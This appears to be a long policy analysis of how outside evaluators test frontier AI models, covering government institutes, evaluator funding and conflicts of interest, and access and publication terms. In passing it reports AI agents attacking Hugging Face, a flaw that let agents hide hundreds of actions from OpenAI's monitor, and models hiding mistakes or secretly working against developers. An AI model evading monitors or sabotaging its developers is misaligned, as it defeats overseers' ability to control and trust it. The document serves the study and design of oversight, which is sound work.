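DualChem, the chemistry benchmark, comes closer to a set of results. Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models on it and found that they were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching about 67%. FedScoop reports that the models' judgments of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts'. Scale's researchers had also expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such relationship. The public got these useful findings about safeguards while CAISI's own assessments were halted.

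However, Scale built the test, ran it and announced the results. Under a joint research agreement the company and the centre signed in February 2025, the government chose the subject and Scale supplied much of the expertise in building tests. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the government must analyse the findings and make the policy decisions, and that his company could build more such tests in any field officials cared about. This division of work is sensible if officials can tell a good test from a bad one, but an agency that always buys its tests may never learn to do so.

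Scale is also partly owned by an AI developer, Meta, which bought a 49% stake in June 2025. Nothing suggests that the stake affected DualChem, whose questions were written by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge. But CAISI would need its own chemists and test designers to rule out any influence.

The centre can't afford many specialists or tests. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year. If an experienced specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark cost about $360,000, so 28 similar rounds of testing would use up the entire budget. A developer could let the centre use its models for free, but the centre would then depend on the developer's generosity as well as its permission.

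More money would not solve every problem with testing methods. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. CAISI may therefore be silent about some risks because it has no reliable findings to report.

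### The framework nobody released

Trump's June order gave officials until 1 August to finish the voluntary testing framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline but classified the benchmarks and thresholds. The White House did not publish the framework itself, although it was not classified.

Reports differ on how much the developers knew. Constantin says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people who said that those companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Both accounts could be true if the final text differed from the draft. Semafor also points out that companies not invited to the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. This would give large developers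 an advantage over small ones, even if the White House did not intend it.

The framework was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether one had taken place. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman said so. He called the process "productive", but a developer that had a worse experience could have kept it private. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House in a letter to release the framework. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists still described the government's assessment process as classified. The documents CAISSI published in October and November covered other subjects.

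Security is a reasonable argument for hiding the benchmarks but a much weaker one for withholding an unclassified framework. Officials could have removed sensitive passages and published the rest, including who runs the review, what a developer has to provide and what happens after a bad result. They may have wanted the freedom to change the terms, or to avoid a public argument about them. Neither reason would justify keeping the rules from the people they are meant to protect.

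### What UK AISI does differently

UK AISI has much in common with CAISI. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment to Britain. In February 2025, the government renamed the institute and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services. No act of Parliament gives the institute power to demand a model from a developer. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI described itself as a "constructive partner" to developers and said that the science was too young for outside testers to certify a model as safe. It also hires from the industry. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

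| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $10 million | About $80 million |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Department also promotes AI | Yes | Yes |
| Published guidance on testing in 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Published assessments of models | Halted in June 2026 | Continuing in December 2026 |

The British figure comes from the Associated Press, which says that CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The larger budget lets the institute develop its own methods. It built Inspect, an open-source software framework for running evaluations, and has released an "engineering playbook" for evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That post describes a July meeting in Seoul of a network of government testers, which completed its first guide to good practice. The United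 States belongs to the network, so the two governments agree on much about how to test models, even though they differ on whether to publish the results.

Publishing a test helps outsiders allow for its errors, as they could when UK AISI disclosed the misconfigured router in its Zero Energy test. If CAISI made the same mistake in an unpublished test, perhaps only the officials relying on the result could spot it, and they would have little reason to look if the result suited them.

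But a tester that publishes its findings may still depend on the firms. Suppose that UK AISI expects to test a developer's next ten models, and that a harsh report carries a 20% chance of losing access to all of them. Publishing that report would mean two fewer models tested on average. An honest official could decide that a softer report would protect more people in the long run. The public would see only the softer report, so they could not tell whether the official softened it for that reason or out of cowardice.

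The institute can also choose what to leave out. When it published its first test results in May 2024, it identified the models by colour instead of name, so readers could not tell which company's model had done badly. It has since reported tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra by name. But outsiders still don't have a complete list of its tests, so they cannot work out how often it finds a problem and does not report it.

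UK AISI has, however, reported a gap in its own access. Its director's letter about Claude Mythos 5.1 showed members of Parliament where their government lacked information, while members of the US Congress had to ask why CAISI's assessments had stopped. A British minister could probably order the same silence, since the institute's publishing has no more legal protection than its access to models.

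### Secrecy and partial disclosure

Some results should stay secret. A report could reveal how testers beat a safeguard, or which model is best for attacking power stations and so which one spies would want to steal. UK AISI points out that modelling a risk in detail often requires highly sensitive information about how an attack would work and who might attempt it. Exact thresholds are also sensitive, because a developer could adjust its model to score just below them. Developers may also share more with a government they trust to be discreet, at least while sharing is voluntary.

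These arguments are a better reason to keep a test's details secret than its conclusion. OpenAI itself announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, so attackers would have learned very little from a government report of the same finding. UK AISI has also published the success rates of named models in simulated attacks.

CAISSI could therefore publish a short entry for every model it tests. The entry would give the model's name, the test dates, the kinds of risk covered, the number of trials, and whether the tester had the full model or only the public version. It would also record whether the model crossed a threshold and whether the developer changed anything as a result. Officials could delay an entry for a few weeks while the developer fixed a flaw. If they tested 15 models and reported on nine, the list would show that six reports were missing.

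The full reports would remain classified, but the centre could make them hard to rewrite unnoticed by publishing a digital fingerprint of each one on the day staff finish it. A program called a hash function turns any document into a short string of characters. Changing one word produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically work back from the string to the document. Staff would add some random characters first, so that nobody could guess the text of a short report and check the guess. If the government declassifies the report five years later, anyone can run the same program and see whether the strings match. The fingerprint can't show that the report was honest in the first place, so the testers would have to publish it before anyone in the White House saw the draft.

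Someone with a security clearance should also review the tests, and the federally funded research centres could do this. The Federation of American Scientists compares its proposal for these centres to FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services. It accepts that the proposal would take extra time and money.

Those centres could also measure how good the government's testers are. Medical laboratories routinely receive samples whose contents the sender already knows, to check their accuracy. An assessor could similarly train a hidden fault into ten AI models and mix them with sound ones, so that an agency could not pass by calling every model dangerous. An agency that catches 95% of such faults would miss three or more of the ten only about 1% of the time. The government could publish the score without revealing a weakness in any real product. However, the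 testers would have to believe that the models were genuine, so a developer would need to submit them as if they were its next release.

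## Who pays the outside evaluator

An outside evaluator does not have to protect a minister from embarrassment or sell a model of its own, but it does need money to pay its staff. The developer is the obvious source of funding, since it profits from the model and can use a good report to win customers. But a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can hire a different one next time if it dislikes the report. This gives the evaluator some of the developer's own reasons to stop testing early or play down a bad result.

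### When an honest report pays

Suppose that an evaluator finds a serious fault in a model, and the developer would prefer a softer report. An honest report may cost the evaluator future work, while a soft one may cost it more if somebody finds out. An evaluator that cared only about money would be honest if:

p × L > q × V

Here p is the chance that somebody exposes a soft report, and L is the evaluator's loss if that happens, including other clients, legal costs and perhaps its licence. V is the value of the work the evaluator hopes to get from this developer, and q is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing that work. The expected loss of fees from reporting honestly is therefore qV.

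Suppose an evaluator hopes for $4 million of future work, and an honest report raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. An honest report then costs the evaluator $2 million in expected fees. Suppose also that being caught writing a lenient report would cost it $5 million. If the chance of being caught is 10%, a lenient report costs $500,000 on average, so the evaluator does better financially by being lenient. The average cost of a lenient report reaches $2 million when the chance is 40%, and above that the evaluator does better by being honest.

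An AI evaluator that writes a lenient report probably has a chance of being caught closer to 10% than to 50%. To expose the report, someone has to retest the same version of the model, leak an earlier draft, or trace a real accident back to a fault the report should have identified. Even then, the evaluator can blame bad luck. An evaluator that would rather find nothing can run too few trials to catch a rare fault and truthfully report that it saw none.

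Exposure may also cost less than $5 million. An evaluator whose clients are all developers could even gain business from a reputation for leniency.

Many evaluators took up the work because they worry about AI, and would give up income to report a danger. Money still affects which firms survive, because those that lose contracts by reporting honestly shrink while more accommodating firms grow.

A developer can also get a lenient report without anyone being dishonest. Suppose three honest evaluators catch 90%, 60% and 30% of a model's serious faults. A developer that knows their records can hire the one that catches 30%. If someone else picked the evaluator at random, it would catch 60% on average. Making dishonesty more likely to be exposed would not help here, because the third evaluator is honest.

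### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Economists have tested a solution to this problem on factories. In Gujarat, a state in western India, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and smoke, and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

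Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test new audit rules. Of the 473 eligible plants in two regions, they randomly assigned 233 to the new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. Each plant under the new rules had to accept an auditor the researchers drew at random. A central fund paid a flat fee of about $900 per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fee also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

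Toward the end of the second year the researchers sent the colleges to plants under the old rules too, without warning the auditors. This let them compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys under both systems:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee per audit | About $480 | About $900 |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
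| Colleges' soot and dust readings just under the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found 59% of them above it. Auditors seem to have invented figures just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), which were low enough to pass without looking suspiciously good. Their fees support this. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors could hardly have taken all the measurements for $480.

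The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when a plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new scheme. This is also evidence against the theory, which Duflo and colleagues discuss, that auditors who are close to their clients cannot be impartial whatever their incentives.

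About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new rules than among the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the difference in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The size of the overall effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits.

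The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Two findings suggest that checking and pay both helped. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would be weak alone. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to cover the measurements, a higher fee doesn't stop a plant from bribing the auditor, and return visits do little if a reputation for leniency still wins the next contract.

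### From chimneys to models

The honesty condition explains why the remedy worked. Assigning the auditor and paying it centrally left it almost no fees to lose by reporting honestly, and return visits made a false report more likely to be exposed. AI evaluation has the same conflict of interest, so the same general approach probably applies.

The details are harder to copy for AI. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard measuring method, so when two readings differ widely, one is probably wrong. But two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model could help build a weapon because one was better at drawing out the model's abilities. AI does have the advantage that a developer can keep an exact copy of the version tested, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day. A second evaluator can therefore easily repeat a test if the first saved its questions and settings, but the judgement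 about what to test is still hard to repeat.

Gujarat also had many auditors. In the first year 42 firms took part, and the researchers had more volunteers than plants. But only a few organisations can test a frontier model for advanced hacking. If there were four and two were excluded for ties to the developer, a random draw would only choose between the other two. Both would know they were likely to test that developer's models again, so they might want to stay on good terms with it.

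The regulator in Gujarat could punish the plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or power to about 10% of them at least once. But an honest report on an AI model often goes to a developer that can ignore it, so better evaluations might not make models safer. Even in Gujarat, where a plant could lose its water and electricity for not filing an audit, only about 70% of plants filed one in a typical year, though some of the others had closed or said they were exempt. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

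### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors and far more to lose from exposure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate how likely buyers were to be repaid. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how, if one agency refused to give a security the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another that would. Agencies gave AAA ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities collapsed along with the housing market.

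Credit rating agencies depended almost entirely on their reputation, so in theory they should have guarded it. But while house prices were rising, bad ratings seemed unlikely to be exposed, and the losses came years after the agencies collected their fees. AI evaluators could face a similar delay. If an evaluator misses a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, the mistake might do no visible harm for years and then do a great deal.

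The agencies' models also underestimated how many mortgages could fail at once, so bad incentives were only part of the problem. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to incentives. One compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap was wider where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. The other study found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than its team closer to the business side.

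Reformers mostly left the payment system alone. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge up front, so that their fees would no longer depend on giving a rating the bank liked. This removes the reward for a soft report on the current job, but the bank still decides who gets the next one, so most of V remains in the honesty condition.

### A simulation of a captured evaluator

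*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI market, since nobody can rerun the real one with a different funding system. The simulation has six developers, an evaluator that scores their models, a regulator, a media outlet, four kinds of investor and 51 groups of customers. Each run lasts 40 rounds, and each round represents a month. In some runs the developers, investors and regulator follow fixed rules, and in others a language model plays them and explains its choices.

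To simulate capture, the researchers made the evaluator a company that earns money from developers. Developers could pay to submit a model several times in a round and keep the best score. Paying developers also got an early indication of how new benchmarks would weigh different skills. Richer developers had an extra allowance to spend on submissions.

The effects were small. In the two pairs of runs with a language model, capture widened the gap between a model's published score and how well it met customers' needs by 0.011 and 0.008. The developers' abilities in most skills started between 0.25 and 0.55 on the same scale. The developers' average spending on safety fell by about one percentage point of their budgets. The market tended to become more concentrated in a few developers in 30 runs with fixed rules, though the change could easily have been chance, and became slightly less concentrated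 in the runs with a language model.

The researchers also made an effect easier to see by setting the value of early information high enough for its influence to show above random variation, and by removing the usual three-month delay in reporting results. A real evaluator might therefore distort the market even less in this way. But two pairs of runs are too few to estimate the size of an effect. The researchers also decided how customer satisfaction worked, so the gap between scores and satisfaction partly reflects their assumptions. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and do not claim to predict real markets.

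The simulation also leaves out the most worrying kind of capture, in which an evaluator tones down a report to keep a client. Its evaluator sells extra attempts and information, similar to the advantages that Singh and colleagues said Chatbot Arena gave large developers. The small effects are therefore weak evidence about how an evaluator would behave when deciding whether to report a dangerous fault.

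### Accenture's two jobs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These embedded evaluators have access close to an employee's. On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first, and it will pay Accenture directly. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

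Accenture already had another relationship with Anthropic, which announced in December 2025 that the two were forming a joint business group to persuade companies to use its Claude models and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore makes money when businesses adopt the models it is supposed to evaluate.

Suppose that a harsh report puts at risk $2 million of evaluation fees, as in the earlier example, and $10 million of expected consulting income, for a total of $12 million. Under the honesty condition, if a dishonest report has a 10% chance of being exposed, honesty is more profitable only if exposure would cost the evaluator more than $120 million. A small evaluator doesn't have that much to lose, but Accenture does, because it advises governments and large companies that need to trust it. A scandal could cost it far more than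 the Anthropic account is worth. Outsiders don't know the actual figures, so they can't tell whether Accenture's incentives favor honesty.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted developers not to own or control the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and they opposed any payment that depends on the findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic conflicts with these terms. The rule about other business would probably exclude most large consultancies, since they also sell AI services to their clients.

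Anthropic can argue that it had no better way to start quickly. It acknowledged that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", but no such pool existed, and waiting for one would have meant having no embedded evaluator in the meantime. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal is not exclusive. Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

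Adding evaluators would help more than giving Accenture more clients, because each evaluator would know that another might contradict it. With more clients, Accenture would depend less on Anthropic's fees, but the other developers would be watching how it treated Anthropic and might not want a harsh evaluator inside their own offices. Developers also still pick their reviewers, which experts told Reuters was a concern, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

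### METR and the price of refusing

METR, the nonprofit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In September it was in talks to join Anthropic's embedded evaluation using its own money. It assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review the summary before METR approved the final text. METR earns no fees from Anthropic that it could lose by criticising the company.

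Like UK AISI, METR still needs the developer's permission to examine unreleased models, so V in the honesty condition would stand for access instead of fees. Its reputation for independence gives it some leverage, because people would notice and ask why if a developer shut it out.

Refusing payment hasn't ended doubts about METR's independence. The Straits Times reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. People who have worked together and share a view of AI's dangers may trust one another too readily, even when no payment is involved. Sacks is not neutral about Anthropic, but it is fair to ask about any evaluator's personal ties. Donors can also influence what a nonprofit chooses to study.

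Donations may not be enough either. If Anthropic and Accenture spread their planned investment evenly, they would together spend at least $400 million a year, about five times the budget of UK AISI. That sum may cover much more than testing Anthropic's own models, but donors would still struggle to match it, especially if every large developer needed several evaluators. METR's approach is a good way to run a few independent organisations, but the rest will need money from developers, paid through a channel the developers do not control.

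### Letting somebody else choose

Kalkar and colleagues propose making developers pay for evaluation by independent verification organisations (IVOs) without letting developers choose the evaluator. IVOs are outside evaluators that a public authority licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Two of the group work for Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI, so they have an interest in a well-funded market for such work.

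Under their plan, a law would require developers to pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale that accounts for how much testing their models need. A fund administrator would collect the money, choose the evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor IVOs would have a role in governing it. A separate body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and review the quality of their work, without running evaluations itself.

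When a model needed testing, qualified IVOs would submit testing plans. An independent committee would rule out inadequate plans before comparing prices. Where several IVOs qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. A developer could object that the chosen IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked the right expertise, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay in stages as the IVO finished its work, whatever the result, with no bonus for finding more faults, since a bonus would reward exaggeration.

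The plan also sets aside a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. These tests matter as much as the choice of evaluator, because even an independent evaluator can be lazy, and only somebody checking its work will discourage that. Suppose an IVO no longer fears losing a developer's business but can save $1 million by running fewer trials. If exposure would cost it $5 million, it still gains on average from skimping when the chance of exposure is below 20%.

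The plan has no direct equivalent to Gujarat's pay for accuracy. The fund could get close to it by giving IVOs models with planted faults, as an assessor could do with government testers. It could then send more work to the IVOs that found the faults without raising false alarms.

Auditing and drug regulation offer partial precedents. Publicly traded American companies pay a compulsory fee to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. This shows that a legislature can make an industry pay for supervision, but the companies still choose and pay the auditors. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and they cannot choose a different reviewer. But Congress renews the fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated its performance goals with the industry, so even a compulsory fee can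 give those who pay it some influence.

A pooled AI fund could have the same weakness, because a few developers would pay most of the money. If three of them each contributed a quarter of the budget, losing any one would leave a large shortfall, and all three would have good reason to lobby together for a smaller fund. Kalkar and colleagues suggest financial reserves and a publicly accountable body to approve the fees. That body would protect the fund from developers only if the legislators behind it resisted the same lobbying.

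The fund would also be slower than a private contract. OpenAI sometimes releases models within weeks of each other, which leaves little time to invite plans, compare them, settle objections and test for several weeks. The administrator could save time by assigning an IVO to each developer for a year or two instead of holding a competition for every model. An IVO that stayed longer would understand the developer's systems better, but might grow friendlier with its staff. Gujarat's old rules limited each auditor to three years at a plant, and auditors still filed false reports, so rotation alone would not be enough.

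Developers would also reasonably worry that an assigned evaluator might carry their secrets to a competitor. A company that chooses its own evaluator can avoid a firm that also works for its closest rival. The right to object to documented conflicts would cover some of these cases. But if developers could object to any evaluator with another client in the industry, they might be able to reject everyone except the one they wanted.

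The Gujarat experiment does not show whether an industry would accept such a fee, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves. Fees there had to rise by almost 90% to cover honest audits, not counting the cost of return visits. The polluting plants might have resisted if they had had to pay. The richest AI developers could pay easily, but a small company might decide not to release a model, so the sliding scale would have to be steep.

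Most of the institutions the plan needs don't exist yet. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets a state agency designate IVOs but doesn't require any developer to use one. Unless the law requires evaluation, a fund would depend on developers that volunteer. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar problem. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board, so it doesn't pay the members directly and can't simply stop their pay after an unwelcome ruling. But the board relies on Meta to top up the trust, which Meta isn't obliged to do.

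Anthropic could set up something similar without waiting for a law. It could put several years of evaluation funding into a trust and let trustees with no ties to the company choose the evaluators, including Accenture's successor. The evaluators would then have little reason to please Anthropic until the money began to run out. If OpenAI and Google paid into the same trust, no single developer could end it by leaving, though each could still refuse to give the chosen evaluator access.

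## What outside evaluators may see and publish

An evaluator with its own funding still needs the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public. The developer can therefore shape a review it doesn't fund by withholding records, allowing too little time, narrowing the question or cutting passages before publication. Even an honest evaluator can then publish a misleading report.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to investigate. Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. A more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. A less careful team might have left after two days and based its report on the incomplete set. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent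 at all* (2026) reports that even with six days, the researchers had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings, but said they had not wanted to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They deserve credit for admitting this influence, since readers could not have detected it from the report's wording.

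Narrowing an evaluation's scope can do as much damage as withholding records. Suppose that a developer has ten training runs, and that two of them taught a model to hide its mistakes. An evaluator who examines one run at random has a 20% chance of picking a bad one, and examining three raises the chance of finding at least one to 53%. A developer that knows which runs are clean can reduce either chance to zero by choosing the runs itself. The evaluator could then examine them thoroughly and truthfully report finding nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when people take an accurate finding about one system to describe the whole company.

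### What each level of access can prove

As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few developers have since given a handful of organisations much more access.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can conclude | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | How the product behaved in its tests | What the model could do without its safeguards |
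| An unreleased model without safeguards, and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) | What that version can do, with some evidence of why | Whether other versions behave the same way |
| Internal documents, and answers to written questions | Whether the developer's argument follows from its evidence | Whether the developer left something out |
| Code, training records and interviews with chosen staff | Whether training encouraged a fault and whether monitoring would catch it, within the agreed scope | What happened outside that scope |
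| Access close to an employee's | Whether daily practice matches the company's rules | Whether the company has hidden something carefully |

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work with different levels of access. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and judged whether the redactions were reasonable. To review what Anthropic had written about automated research, METR used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this material can spot weak arguments but will struggle to notice facts that nobody wrote down.

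Evaluators who can read a company's code can find faults that talking to a model would not reveal. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher into OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and the terms did not let them disclose OpenAI's redactions.

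Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release comes too late, because a model can do serious damage while a company is still using it internally, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it stood to benefit from the conclusion. But the example supports the conclusion, since a test of the final version could not have prevented an attack that happened earlier in development.

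Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence a reader can place in them. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and assess risks across the whole company. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out any important deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, but think that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. So even the best embedded evaluator in 2026 has to trust the company to some extent.

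In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, proposed AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for their work. It covers evaluators' access, payment that depends on the findings, and the recusal of people with conflicts of interest. Anyone who reads the contract can see whether payment depends on the findings, but access is much harder to judge because an outsider would need to know what the evaluator did not see. The standard is voluntary, so it is most useful as disclosure. The nonprofit lab Transluce plans to use it to document the terms of its review of OpenAI.

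### The argument over editorial control

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access", and days later the company said they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI then published principles for assessors that included time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This condition is reasonable if the time is limited. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish it.

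Two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously said that, as recently as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed. Anthropic said the sources' description did not fit all of its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

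A developer's right to redact confidential information can amount to a right to approve the whole report if the contract defines that information broadly enough. Reuters saw one contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the definition covered every test result, the developer could block the whole report without a formal veto.

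More than 200 researchers have signed the September letter on embedded evaluators, which also calls for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that developers signed later that month included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI fired three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed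 this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

Both accounts could be true, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. OpenAI may have had good grounds for firing them, but other employees could still conclude that talking to evaluators is dangerous. This matters because evaluators often don't know what to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

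A developer could make its staff less afraid to talk to embedded evaluators by putting in writing what they may discuss and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. It would also have to tell staff how to raise a concern that falls outside the limits.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had moved into its offices. Clubic reports that they have company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to treat them as colleagues. The METR staff cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the design because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when the question is important enough.

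METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can only require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Readers would then know that something was missing, which they can't tell when a system card doesn't mention a test.

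METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. On the middle tier, evaluators see less but can still publish without approval, subject to the same redactions. On the lowest, they carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest tier while it reviews the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic reasonably argues that new evaluators must first show they can keep secrets and do the work. But a new evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic, which makes that decision.

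### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is more like a contractor's than an auditor's.

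The terms vary a great deal, even between evaluators at the same developer:

| Review | Team or length | Limits on publication | Can the evaluator disclose the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two people, three weeks | Broad summary only | Not the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Redactions in fixed categories | Yes, and it can call them excessive |
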